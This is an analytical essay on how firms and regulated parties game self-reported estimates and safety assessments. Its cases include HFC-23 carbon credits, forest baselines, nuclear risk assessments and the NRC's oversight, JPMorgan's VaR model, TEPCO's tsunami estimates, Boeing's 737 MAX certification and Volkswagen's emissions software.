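HFC-23 is a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and each tonne warms the climate over 10,000 times as much as a tonne of CO2. Under the Clean Development Mechanism, a United Nations scheme that let projects in developing countries sell credits to richer ones, factories earned credits for capturing and destroying HFC-23. Without credits or regulation, a factory had no commercial reason to destroy the gas. These projects were therefore very likely additional, so they avoided the main problem with wind farms.

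But the factory controlled how much waste gas it made. If a plant that produces 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant lets its waste HFC-23 rise from 2% to 3% of output, it can destroy another 100 tonnes of the gas and earn more than a million extra credits. The meters are accurate and the gas is destroyed, but the factory made the extra gas to earn credits for destroying it.

Schneider examined 19 of these projects. At two of them, the factory produced less waste gas during periods when the rules stopped it from claiming credits. Schneider and Kollmuss found the same behaviour in Russia, under a related United Nations scheme. Plants that destroyed HFC-23 or SF6 abruptly increased their production of waste gas once they could earn more credits from it. At the SF6 plants, the rate reached 85 times the standard value published by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

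This evidence comes from only a handful of plants, but it shows motive more clearly than any comparison of forests. The same factory made more waste gas when it could earn money from the gas than when it couldn't. Similarly, carmakers began to overstate emissions when a high figure became useful to them. The mechanism's board changed the rules for HFC-23, but most plants had stopped issuing credits for lack of demand before the new rules applied to them, so nobody learned how well those rules worked.

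### Baselines for a whole jurisdiction

Verra is replacing its early forest methods with VM0048. Under the new method, a data provider with no direct financial stake in the credits calculates average deforestation across a jurisdiction, such as a province or country, over the previous five or six years. A spatial model then divides the expected clearing among parts of the forest, and each project uses the share assigned to its land as its baseline.

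If a province with a million hectares of forest loses 1% of it a year, the model distributes 10,000 hectares of clearing across the province. A developer can't raise that total by choosing a reference region or decade with more clearing, or a steeper trend. According to Swinfield and colleagues, this removes a major source of bias. They are less satisfied with the spatial model, because such models contributed to the old problem. The map could also repeat California's mistake. If it assigns too much clearing to some remote valleys and too little to others, the average for the province will be right, but developers will want to set up projects in the valleys with too much.

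The evidence on the forecasts is mixed. In jurisdictions without a programme, actual deforestation has differed from forecasts of this kind by as much as 100%. Errors in both directions would roughly cancel out if jurisdictions joined at random. But a government that expects clearing to fall anyway has more reason to join, and measuring it against the old average would then reward it for a decline that was already coming.

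The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an independent body that sets a quality standard for credits, now also gives buyers a check on methods. In 2024 it approved VM0048 and rejected the existing methods for renewable energy. The Council can rule out the most generous methods, but its approval of a method doesn't establish that an individual project's baseline is right.

The new United Nations crediting scheme under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement requires baselines to be set below business as usual and adjusted downwards over time. In the opening example, a 10% reduction would lower the inflated baseline from 2% to 1.8% and the credits from 60,000 to 52,000, still more than four times the real saving. An honest developer's baseline would fall from 0.8% to 0.72% and its credits from 12,000 to 8,800, a loss of 27% compared with 13% for the developer with the inflated baseline.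 A uniform cut is a reasonable margin for uncertainty, but it can't correct a baseline that is several times too high.

Swinfield and colleagues recommend that registries stop forecasting and issue credits only after comparing the project with matched land over the same years. Some methods for tree planting and improved forest management already work this way. Developers wouldn't know in advance how many credits they would get, which would make it harder to raise money, and fewer credits would mean higher prices. West and colleagues warn in their 2023 preprint that once payment depends on the comparison land, somebody could degrade that land to make the project look better. A registry could make this harder by keeping the plots' locations secret until it has issued the credits.

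## Judging nuclear safety analyses when accidents are too rare to count

Nobody can watch a reactor for 100,000 years to see how often its core melts, so nuclear regulators have to judge the analysis itself. American applicants submit two kinds of analysis, which deal with uncertainty in opposite ways.

One kind of safety analysis simulates a list of design-basis accidents, such as the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. The applicant assumes that the accident happens, makes other deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and has to show that the safety systems would still keep the fuel within fixed limits. Probability matters only in deciding which accidents are credible enough to go on the list. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives a meteor strike as an example of an event that engineers left off.

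The second kind, the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), uses realistic assumptions and tries to cover every sequence of failures that matters.

### The hearings on emergency core cooling

Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down, because the products of fission go on decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to refill the reactor before the metal cladding around the fuel overheats. By 1970 nobody had tried this on a full-size reactor. The evidence that it would work came from computer codes written by the companies that sold the reactors.

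The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, ran tests on a small model in Idaho. Much of the emergency water left through the broken pipe without cooling the core. Some AEC specialists said that the computer codes relied on crude assumptions and couldn't predict the effects of a large break. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1975), the AEC issued interim criteria in June 1971 that took account of the tests, and opened a full rulemaking that November.

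The hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973. Just before they began, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1972), the AEC's panel of outside experts, wrote that some of the interim assumptions were restrictive because of uncertainty about how the emergency cooling would behave. In 1973 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued to stop plants the AEC had licensed under these criteria. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), he complained that the criteria rested on "inadequate, incomplete and unverified information" and that the AEC had ignored the heads of its own cooling research programme.

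At the end of 1973 the AEC let vendors keep their codes but took several of the most uncertain choices away from them. Its rule, known as Appendix K, prescribes the assumptions that vendors must use in their codes.

| Question | What the applicant must assume |
|---|---|
| Reactor power before the break | 2% above the licensed level |
| Heat from radioactive decay | 20% above the values in a 1971 standard |
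| Emergency water pumped in while steam is still rushing out of a broken inlet pipe | None of it reaches the core |
| Condition of the safety equipment | The most damaging single failure has happened |

The first two assumptions alone add 22% to the decay heat (1.02 × 1.20). Even with these assumptions, the calculated cladding temperature must stay below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), and no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness may oxidise.

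A vendor can't gain by taking an optimistic view of any question in the table. A reviewer only has to confirm that the code contains the required assumption, which is much easier than deciding whether a different one is more accurate. Even so, in late 1974 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reported that all four vendors' models would conform to Appendix K only after the vendors made further changes that the regulatory staff required.

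An analysis that uses prescribed pessimistic assumptions doesn't estimate what would actually happen, so it can't show whether a different accident deserves more attention. Its margins also protect only against errors that somebody thought of. But the assumptions do give vendors a reason to pay for experiments, because the regulator may relax an assumption if the data are good. The unfavourable standard values in the European truck simulator create the same incentive.

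New experiments showed that some assumptions were more pessimistic than the uncertainty justified. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation in 1975, set out options for relaxing those assumptions. One was to allow realistic models if the applicant also evaluated the uncertainty in the result. In a memo (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1985), staff agreed that the rule should require "a high degree of certainty" and that the 95% figure should go in the accompanying text. The NRC adopted this option in 1988. An applicant that uses it regains some discretion, because the applicant has to estimate how wrong its own code might be.

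### How one assumption can dominate a PRA

To build a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the analyst draws an event tree, which starts with a mishap such as a loss of outside power and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. For each system, the analyst uses a fault tree to trace its failure back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Plants can often count how many times parts fail, but core damage is too rare to count, so the analyst looks up the parts' failure rates and combines them to estimate how often core damage would occur.

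Suppose a plant has two backup generators, each of which fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both generators fail 1 time in 10,000. But they may share a batch of bad fuel, or a technician may make the same mistake on both. If 5% of failures have a shared cause that disables both, the chance that both fail is:

0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00059

This is about six times higher, and 85% of it comes from the shared causes. The table extends the calculation to core damage, based on the assumptions that the plant loses outside power once in 20 years and that, when both generators fail, the operators act too late to prevent it one time in ten.

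| Share of generator failures with a shared cause | Chance that both fail | Core damage from this sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 in 10,000 | Once in 2 million years |
| 1% | 2.0 in 10,000 | Once in 1 million years |
| 5% | 5.9 in 10,000 | Once in 340,000 years |
| 10% | 10.8 in 10,000 | Once in 185,000 years |

A third generator would cut the chance of total failure a hundredfold if failures were independent, but by only 15% if 5% of failures disabled all three.

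Records may not settle what fraction of generator failures have a shared cause. If a database lists 100 failures and five had a shared cause, the true fraction could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 11%. The count also depends on how analysts classify each failure. If a technician finds water in one generator's fuel and drains the other before anyone tries to start it, engineers could reasonably disagree about whether that was a shared failure. Reclassifying two of the five as separate failures lowers the estimated chance of losing both generators by a third.

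An operator can gain from such a choice. When an operator asks to relax a requirement, the NRC, under its guidance, treats an increase in core-damage frequency of less than one in a million a year as very small and examines larger increases more closely. If the request created the sequence in the table, the increase would be just below that threshold with a shared-cause figure of 1% and well above it with 5%.

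### The Reactor Safety Study and the Lewis review

Shared causes of failure had already made earlier estimates unreliable. In the 1960s, a contractor told the AEC that a catastrophic accident would happen between once in 10⁸ and once in 10¹⁶ years. Bartel points out that at the lower rate, a reactor would run for 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC attributed these figures to the difficulty of estimating common-cause accidents, and decided not to publish the study for which it had wanted them.

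In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead more than 50 contractors and staff in a much larger attempt to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. The result was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400. It estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years, with an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. Muntzing, the AEC's director of regulation, had reviewed the draft. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, he called it optimistic about some of the consequences of an accident but agreed that the risk was very low.

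After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to examine Rasmussen's study. The group included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but severely criticised many of the calculations. They couldn't tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated its uncertainty.

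Their main example concerned the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail. One rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail 1 time in 10¹². If 1% of single failures take the other two rods with them, all three fail 1 time in a million. Rasmussen's team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean:

√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

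The ordinary average of the same two numbers is about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues objected that the lower bound was absurdly low and that nothing justified placing the true value midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale.

Another example came from a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975. Four relief valves failed after five and a half hours, and Rasmussen's team wanted to know how likely they had been to fail sooner, when the reactor was boiling off water faster. The team assumed that the valves were equally likely to fail at any moment, set their average survival time to the five and a half hours observed, and calculated a 63% chance of earlier failure. But those assumptions give 1 − 1/e, or 63%, for any observed time, so the result contained no information about the valves.

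Some of the errors made reactors look less safe. Lewis and colleagues found that regulators' habitual pessimism had influenced many uncertain parameters, and that the study didn't account for operators improvising in an emergency, as they had at Browns Ferry. This looks more like error than gaming. But according to Hendrie (1979), the policy statement that the NRC's chairman sent to Congress, Lewis concluded that the executive summary had been "written as a public statement that reactors were safe". The study's team worked for a government agency and weren't applying for a licence, but the agency had spent decades promoting nuclear power.

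In that statement, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. It still supported wider use of PRA, but told its staff to use the study's probabilities mainly to compare designs or requirements, and never as the principal basis for a decision. Comparisons are more reliable because an error that inflates the probability of every accident sequence by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. However, an error about shared causes may affect some sequences much more than others, which can change the order.

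Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began when pumps failed and a relief valve stuck open, which let cooling water escape slowly. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than people had thought, and that the large pipe break, the subject of the hearings, contributed less. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says the study regained its reputation because it had identified the main weaknesses behind the accident. Its findings are good evidence that a PRA can direct attention to the right problems, but the accident doesn't validate the figure of once in 20,000 years.

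### What an accident-free record can prove

If a reactor has a constant chance p of a core melt each year, the chance of no melt in n years is about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is 3.0. After n reactor-years with no accident, a regulator can therefore be 95% confident only that the annual chance is below 3/n.

When Lewis and colleagues wrote, the largest American reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which put the upper bound on the annual chance of a melt at 1 in 100 per reactor. Supporting a claim of 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 reactor-years without a melt, or about 700 years of operation by the world's roughly 430 power reactors. A new design has no operating record, and if ten such plants ran for 40 years without a melt, that would show only that the annual chance was below about 1 in 130.

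A serious understatement of risk could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose the operators of 100 reactors each estimate the risk of a core melt at 1 in 100,000 a year when it is really 1 in 10,000. There would still be a 90% chance that all 100 reactors would run for ten years without a core melt, compared with 99% if the estimates were correct. Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, disagreed with his colleagues on this point. He doubted that analysts could use the method to show with high confidence that the chance of a core melt was well below the upper limit implied by operating experience.

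### Comparing the estimates with accidents and near misses

Lewis and colleagues reported a comparison between one of the Reactor Safety Study's estimates and a near miss. During a test at a reactor in Germany, staff found that the system for shutting it down quickly didn't work. This was one failure in 659 reactor-years. The system was tested monthly, so a failure would go unnoticed for two weeks on average. That implies the system would be out of order about 6 of every 100,000 times it was needed, which is four to five times the study's estimate. Even if the estimate was right, there was about a 20% chance of at least one such failure in that time.

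The industry responded to the review with its own comparisons. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* draws on critiques by the Electric Power Research Institute, the power companies' research body. It concludes that the study most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12 and could not have understated it by as much as a factor of four. It also concedes to Lewis that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, compares the study's predictions with operating experience. It cites an institute report that found the error bounds perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly".

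Commercial power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide. Five have had core melts: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, where the tsunami was higher than the operator had planned for. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the 1975 estimate. Defenders of PRA can object that Chernobyl's design would not have been licensed in the West and that a single event caused all three Fukushima melts. Excluding Chernobyl and counting Fukushima once gives about one accident per 10,000 reactor-years, but with only two accidents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between one in 3,000 and one in 80,000.

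The 1975 estimate is within that range. At an average of one in 100,000, the chance of two or more accidents would have been less than 2%, which is hard to reconcile with the record. But operators have improved their plants after each accident, so the past average may overstate today's risk. An average also can't show whether a particular operator's PRA understates the risk. Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis group who later ran the NRC's research office, said in 2015 that the study's frequencies were "more or less right". The record is too short to confirm or refute his judgement.

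Near misses are more common than accidents, but regulators need a model to interpret them. Suppose 1,000 reactor-years produce 20 incidents, and in each one the plant had a 1 in 1,000 chance of going on to core damage. The expected number of core damage accidents is 0.02, or one in 50,000 reactor-years. The 20 incidents are observed, but the 1 in 1,000 chance comes from a PRA. If the model leaves out a shared cause of failure, the estimate from near misses will usually leave it out as well.

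### Peer review in place of a full official review

Lewis and colleagues called the Reactor Safety Study inscrutable and said this made it hard for outsiders to check. The NRC agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate, and it now depends on peer review for operators' probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). Under Regulatory Guide 1.200, which covers ordinary water-cooled reactors, reviewers check an operator's base PRA, its general model of the plant, against an engineering standard so that NRC staff don't need to review it in depth.

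The guide still allows staff to do a more detailed review. An unofficial working draft of a later revision, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1395* (2022), lists new reactors, unusual requests and novel methods among the cases that may need one.

The peer reviewers are independent of the plant, but most are PRA specialists from elsewhere in the industry, working for other operators, reactor vendors or consultancies. The operator usually arranges the review. The industry's trade body wrote the instructions for conducting reviews and for closing the problems that reviewers find, and a group of reactor owners wrote the NRC-endorsed requirements for reviewing newly developed methods.

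It makes sense to use reviewers from other plants because few other people understand a probabilistic risk assessment of this size, and operators have a stake in one another's safety because an accident at one plant damages the whole industry. But these reviewers know that colleagues from other plants will review their own models, which may discourage them from being strict. The arrangement lacks the random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements used in the Gujarat pollution audits.

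Peer review is probably better at catching departures from the standard, such as a missing fault tree, than at testing assumptions that most of the profession shares. If every operator takes its figure for generators failing together from the same database, a reviewer who uses that database in their own work is unlikely to question it.

### The regulator's own plant models

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has its own model of each plant. Its *Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) Model Quality Assurance Plan* (2013) describes how Idaho National Laboratory maintains these models. Staff use the SPAR models to judge how serious an inspection finding was and how close an incident came to core damage. The models follow a standard method and normally use industry-average failure rates, so an operator can't lower the result by choosing a favourable method or period of data.

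In 2005 the NRC compared its SPAR models with operators' probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). About 80% of the SPAR core-damage frequencies were within a factor of two of the operators' figures. Most differences arose because operators used data from their own plants, but in some cases a few key modelling assumptions caused large gaps. This agreement is much closer than the uncertainty in either model would suggest. A factor of two is small for a PRA, where a single shared-cause parameter can change the estimated frequency of one accident sequence by more than that, though it would be an enormous difference in a bank's capital.

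The comparison is a limited test of gaming because the 80% figure doesn't show how often the operator's estimate was the lower one. A lower estimate could also be legitimate, since a plant with better equipment than average should have one. The NRC could look for patterns across plants, such as lower estimates from operators with pending requests, much as researchers compared banks that had more to gain from a low probability of default with banks that had less.

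The two sets of models may also agree because they share information. SPAR models must represent the plant as the operator built and runs it, and the NRC consults operators about disputed assumptions. When the NRC had two SPAR models peer-reviewed in 2009, the owners' groups helped. The reviewers noted that Idaho had limited access to data and resources, but considered the models suitable for checking operators' PRAs and raising questions about them. That seems fair, because SPAR fault trees are usually less detailed than the operators', so staff can use them to spot a surprising risk estimate but may need the operator's help to explain it.

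The regulator's models need checking too. In 2006 the NRC's inspector general recommended a formal written process to keep them consistent with the plants they represent. That recommendation led to the quality plan for the models.

### The changes of 2026

An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to make a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. On 1 July 2026 the agency proposed a 553-page rule with 17 sets of changes (Power Magazine, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The rule would define design-basis events so that safety analyses focus on "credible, realistic risks", and would allow more risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive requirements. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism". He expected the commission to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

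The relaxation of Appendix K shows that allowing less conservative models can be reasonable when experiments have reduced the uncertainty. It is harder to justify for new designs with little or no operating experience. If the applicant's analysis helps to establish which events are credible, an estimate of an accident's frequency that is too low could remove that accident from the design basis, and the applicant would no longer have to show that the safety systems can handle it.

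In October the NRC finished a rule that lets applicants for commercial licences reuse analyses and test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that the agency received nearly 140 comments. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and the reactor developers Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, considered the usual process slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, feared the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. They pointed out that some of the data might be classified and that the departments' risk thresholds and containment practices differ from those for commercial plants.

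The NRC answered that nothing in the rule allows it "to forego an independent review", and added a passage confirming that applicants must meet the same safety standards as before. Under its draft guidance from the spring, staff could "adjust the focus and depth" of their review where either department had already reviewed a design feature, according to the National Law Review (2026). The topics include which accidents to analyse and how much radioactive material they would release.

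Both sides could be right, because the NRC can make every decision itself and still check fewer calculations than it used to. Reusing a test result saves effort at little risk, since a good measurement is valid no matter who paid for it. Relying on another agency's judgement about a model is riskier, particularly when that agency is sponsoring the reactor. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

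The NRC is also trying out environmental reviews that applicants draft themselves, as some applicants begin to use AI to prepare licence documents. On 9 October 2026 it published a draft environmental impact statement for four reactors in Texas, which the applicant, Fermi America, had prepared under NRC supervision. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the draft recommends granting the licence if the separate safety review succeeds. The NRC says that it must evaluate the statement independently and take responsibility for its contents, and that its staff based the recommendation on their own review as well as the applicant's document. It expects to save time and money by avoiding duplication. But staff can easily miss a question that an applicant's draft leaves out, because they don't have to decide which questions to ask, as they would if they wrote the draft themselves.

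All these changes depend more on staff judgement, and the NRC has been losing staff faster than usual. The White House's budget for fiscal 2027 would cut nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced, and that "interns and fellows" would replace them. A junior reviewer can check whether an applicant followed a standard, but it takes more experience to notice that an accident sequence is missing or that a figure for shared failures is too low for an unfamiliar design. A new reactor may also have no operating record to reveal the mistake later.

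## What official inquiries found inside firms

Studies of loans, cars and forests show that firms' estimates often favour the firms, but they rarely show why. Official inquiries can sometimes find the reasons in e-mails, drafts and recorded phone calls. The US House committee that investigated Boeing's 737 MAX collected about 600,000 pages of records, and the Japanese parliament's commission on the Fukushima accident interviewed 1,167 people. Records like these can show what other estimates a firm had when it chose the one it used.

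Such records can't show how common the conduct is, though. Suppose 30 of 100 coastal power companies have each shelved an alarming flood estimate. A flood hits one of the 30, and investigators find the estimate in its files. They would have found the same thing if no other company had shelved one. Hindsight is also a problem, because a large company produces many forecasts and people notice the one that came true after an accident.

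### JPMorgan's new trading model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. In January 2012, the portfolio helped push the whole bank's value-at-risk (VaR) over its limit of $125 million. Senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. JPMorgan's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) explains that they expected a new model to lower the VaR.

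The bank's Model Review Group approved the new model in late January. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported in March 2013 that the model had cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The lower figure ended the breach without any reduction in the positions. Over the first quarter of 2012, the portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion at face value. It lost about $400 million on one day in April, and at least $6.2 billion in all.

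Part of the fall in VaR came from a spreadsheet error. The modeller wanted to measure how much default rates moved, as a percentage of the average of the old and new rates. If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the change is 0.2 points, the average is 2.1%, and the movement is 9.5%. But the spreadsheet divided by the sum of the two rates, 4.2%, and got 4.8%. This mistake halved every movement, so the market looked half as volatile as it was. The bank concluded in its 2013 report that the error had lowered the VaR, but couldn't say by how much.

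The modeller had never built a VaR model before. Staff had to copy and paste data between spreadsheets. According to the trade magazine CFO, the reviewers called this process "error prone", but the bank never automated it. The reviewers had approved the model on the understanding that the office would fix the problem, but nobody made sure that it did. The reviewers also did little backtesting of their own. The bank's report found some evidence that pressure from the office to finish made the reviewers hurry and made them more willing to overlook the flaws.

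The Senate subcommittee found more direct evidence of motive in a separate discussion about capital. The same modeller sent an e-mail headed "Optimizing regulatory capital", about dividing the positions between models to lower the capital requirement. In a recorded phone call, a colleague advised him not to put such things in e-mails.

JPMorgan had told its main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, that the new model would cut the VaR of the bank's Chief Investment Office by 44%. The supervisor asked no questions at the time.

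In its defence, the bank said its staff believed the old model overstated risk, and that new Basel rules required a better one anyway. Both points are plausible. The bank admitted poor judgement and weak controls, and after the losses it went back to the old model, which raised the office's reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. ABF Journal (2013) quotes the bank's statement that its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, bore ultimate responsibility but had "responded forcefully" once he understood the problem. Managers investigating their own bank have an obvious reason to blame mistakes, but the Senate subcommittee, which judged the bank's intentions much more harshly, gave largely the same account of how the model was built and approved.

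American and British regulators fined JPMorgan just over $1 billion in 2013, mainly for poor controls, misleading disclosures and, in one case, reckless trading. The SEC, the American securities regulator, noted in its order that the bank had described its disclosure controls as effective in the quarterly report it filed on the day it announced a $2 billion loss. Prosecutors charged two employees with hiding losses by misstating the value of the positions, but dropped the charges in 2017. No court decided whether anyone had chosen the VaR model because it gave a lower number.

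### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the first four reactors at Fukushima Daiichi on ground 10 metres above sea level. Its estimate of the highest tsunami the plant might face depended mostly on which earthquakes it considered possible.

| Basis for the estimate | Tsunami height at the plant |
|---|---|
| 1960 tsunami from Chile, used for the original licence | 3.1 m |
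| Japan Society of Civil Engineers' method, 2002 | 5.7 m |
| The same method with newer data, 2009 | 6.1 m |
| A model of the earthquake of the year 869 | About 9 m |
| A large earthquake off Fukushima, which a government panel had called possible in 2002 | 15.7 m |
| Actual tsunami, March 2011 | Up to about 15 m |

TEPCO had the 15.7-metre estimate by March 2008. In June its staff presented it to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division. In July he decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further. The company would keep using the existing method until the Society answered. Staff had told him that a sea wall might take about four years and cost tens of billions of yen (hundreds of millions of dollars).

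The Society's method was the accepted standard, but power companies had paid for the research behind it and their employees sat on the committee that wrote it. The regulator adopted the method without examining it much itself. An internal e-mail that came out in court years later shows that the regulator asked TEPCO in 2002 to calculate the effect of an earthquake off Fukushima. TEPCO's staff resisted for about 40 minutes, and the regulator gave way. In 2009 the company told the regulator about the estimate of roughly 9 metres, but it did not report the 15.7-metre estimate until 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

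The main parliamentary inquiry, NAIIC, was the first independent commission in the history of Japan's Diet. *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (Common Dreams, 2012) reports that the commission rejected TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen the disaster. It found that TEPCO's managers and the regulators had "deliberately postponed decisions". The passages in beSpacific's *Report* show that the commission blamed collusion and a faulty regulatory system, not any individual's incompetence.

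*Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of the four main inquiries, reports that the bodies that set them up distrusted one another and expected the other reports to be slanted, but that the inquiries mostly identified the same fundamental problems. This agreement provides some reassurance about bias, although TEPCO's own report was a partial exception. TEPCO moved closer to the others in October 2012, when an internal reform group conceded that the company had feared that new safety measures would make the public doubt the existing plants.

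TEPCO's executives argued that the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate was a trial calculation that used details of an 1896 earthquake further north because nobody had a model for one off Fukushima. Experts disagreed about the government panel's view. The 2011 earthquake was also far stronger than the one in the calculation, and the wave came from a different direction, so a wall designed for the estimate might not have kept the water out. But TEPCO had cheaper options than a wall, such as watertight doors and a generator on higher ground.

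Events at the Tokai plant, further down the coast, suggest that a company could reasonably act on an uncertain forecast instead of delaying. Another company ran that plant, and it raised the sea-pump wall to 6.1 metres after the local government published a higher tsunami estimate. In 2011 the water there reached 5.4 metres, which was higher than the old wall. The new wall protected most of the pumps, and the plant kept enough power to cool its reactor. But the forecast at Tokai required a much smaller and cheaper wall, so the comparison doesn't show what that company would have done with TEPCO's estimate.

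A Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of criminal negligence in 2019, and the Supreme Court upheld the outcome in March 2025, after one of them had died. In a separate shareholder suit, a court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay the company about ¥13 trillion. The Tokyo High Court reversed that decision in June 2025 because it found the 2002 assessment not reliable enough to oblige them to stop the reactors and build defences. The inquiries and the courts had much the same documents but reached different conclusions, partly because an inquiry can consider what a careful company should have done, while a criminal court has to decide whether particular people broke the law.

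### Pilot response times and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of certifying an aircraft to its maker. Under a system called Organization Designation Authorization, selected Boeing employees check designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. About 1,500 people did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91. In an internal survey that year, 39% of the Boeing employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

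The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. The safety assessment that Boeing gave the FAA listed a limit of 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement each time the software activated. In 2016, Boeing extended the software to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees but didn't update the assessment.

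The assessment also assumed that if the software activated by mistake, pilots would react correctly within about four seconds. The software turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds. If a pilot took ten seconds to react, the stabiliser would move the full 2.5 degrees. The software could also activate again five seconds after the pilot corrected it, and two full activations without enough correction could push the stabiliser to its limit.

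The assumption about pilots allowed Boeing to rate a mistaken activation in normal flight as "major", meaning it must happen less than once in 100,000 flight hours. A "catastrophic" rating would have set the limit at once in a billion hours and prohibited any design in which a single fault could cause a mistaken activation. As built, the software relied on one sensor at a time.

Boeing had evidence against the assumption. The House committee found that in a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the agency. The committee also published minutes of a 2013 meeting at which Boeing staff worried that calling the software a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training.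 Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The captain countered the software more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed. The FAA then estimated that without a fix there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, even if 99 crews in 100 reacted in time. It issued a warning to pilots and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way. The two accidents killed 346 people.

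In October 2019, a joint review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities found that Boeing had not properly updated its certification documents to reflect changes to the software, and that the FAA knew too little about the software to judge whether Boeing's assumptions were adequate. The review also questioned the industry-wide assumption about reaction times.

Boeing had followed a convention that FAA guidance accepted, which supports part of its defence. The company also said that FAA staff had seen the final version of the software in test flights, and the FAA said that extending the software to low speeds hadn't required a new assessment. The defence is weaker for the 2012 simulator session, because Boeing knew of a specific result that contradicted the convention.

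In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to suspend a criminal conspiracy charge. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that he was a scapegoat. The government never charged the other. After years of dispute over whether Boeing had kept to the agreement, a judge dismissed the charge against the company in November 2025 at the government's request. He wrote that he disagreed with the government but lacked the power to refuse.

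### Volkswagen's two engine settings

Volkswagen wanted to sell diesel cars in the United States, where the limit on nitrogen oxides was much stricter than in Europe. According to the facts the company accepted when it pleaded guilty, its engineers realised in 2006 that they couldn't design an engine that met the limit and would still sell well. They wrote software that used signals such as steering, speed and air pressure to recognise the laboratory test. The car cleaned its exhaust fully during the test but much less on the road.

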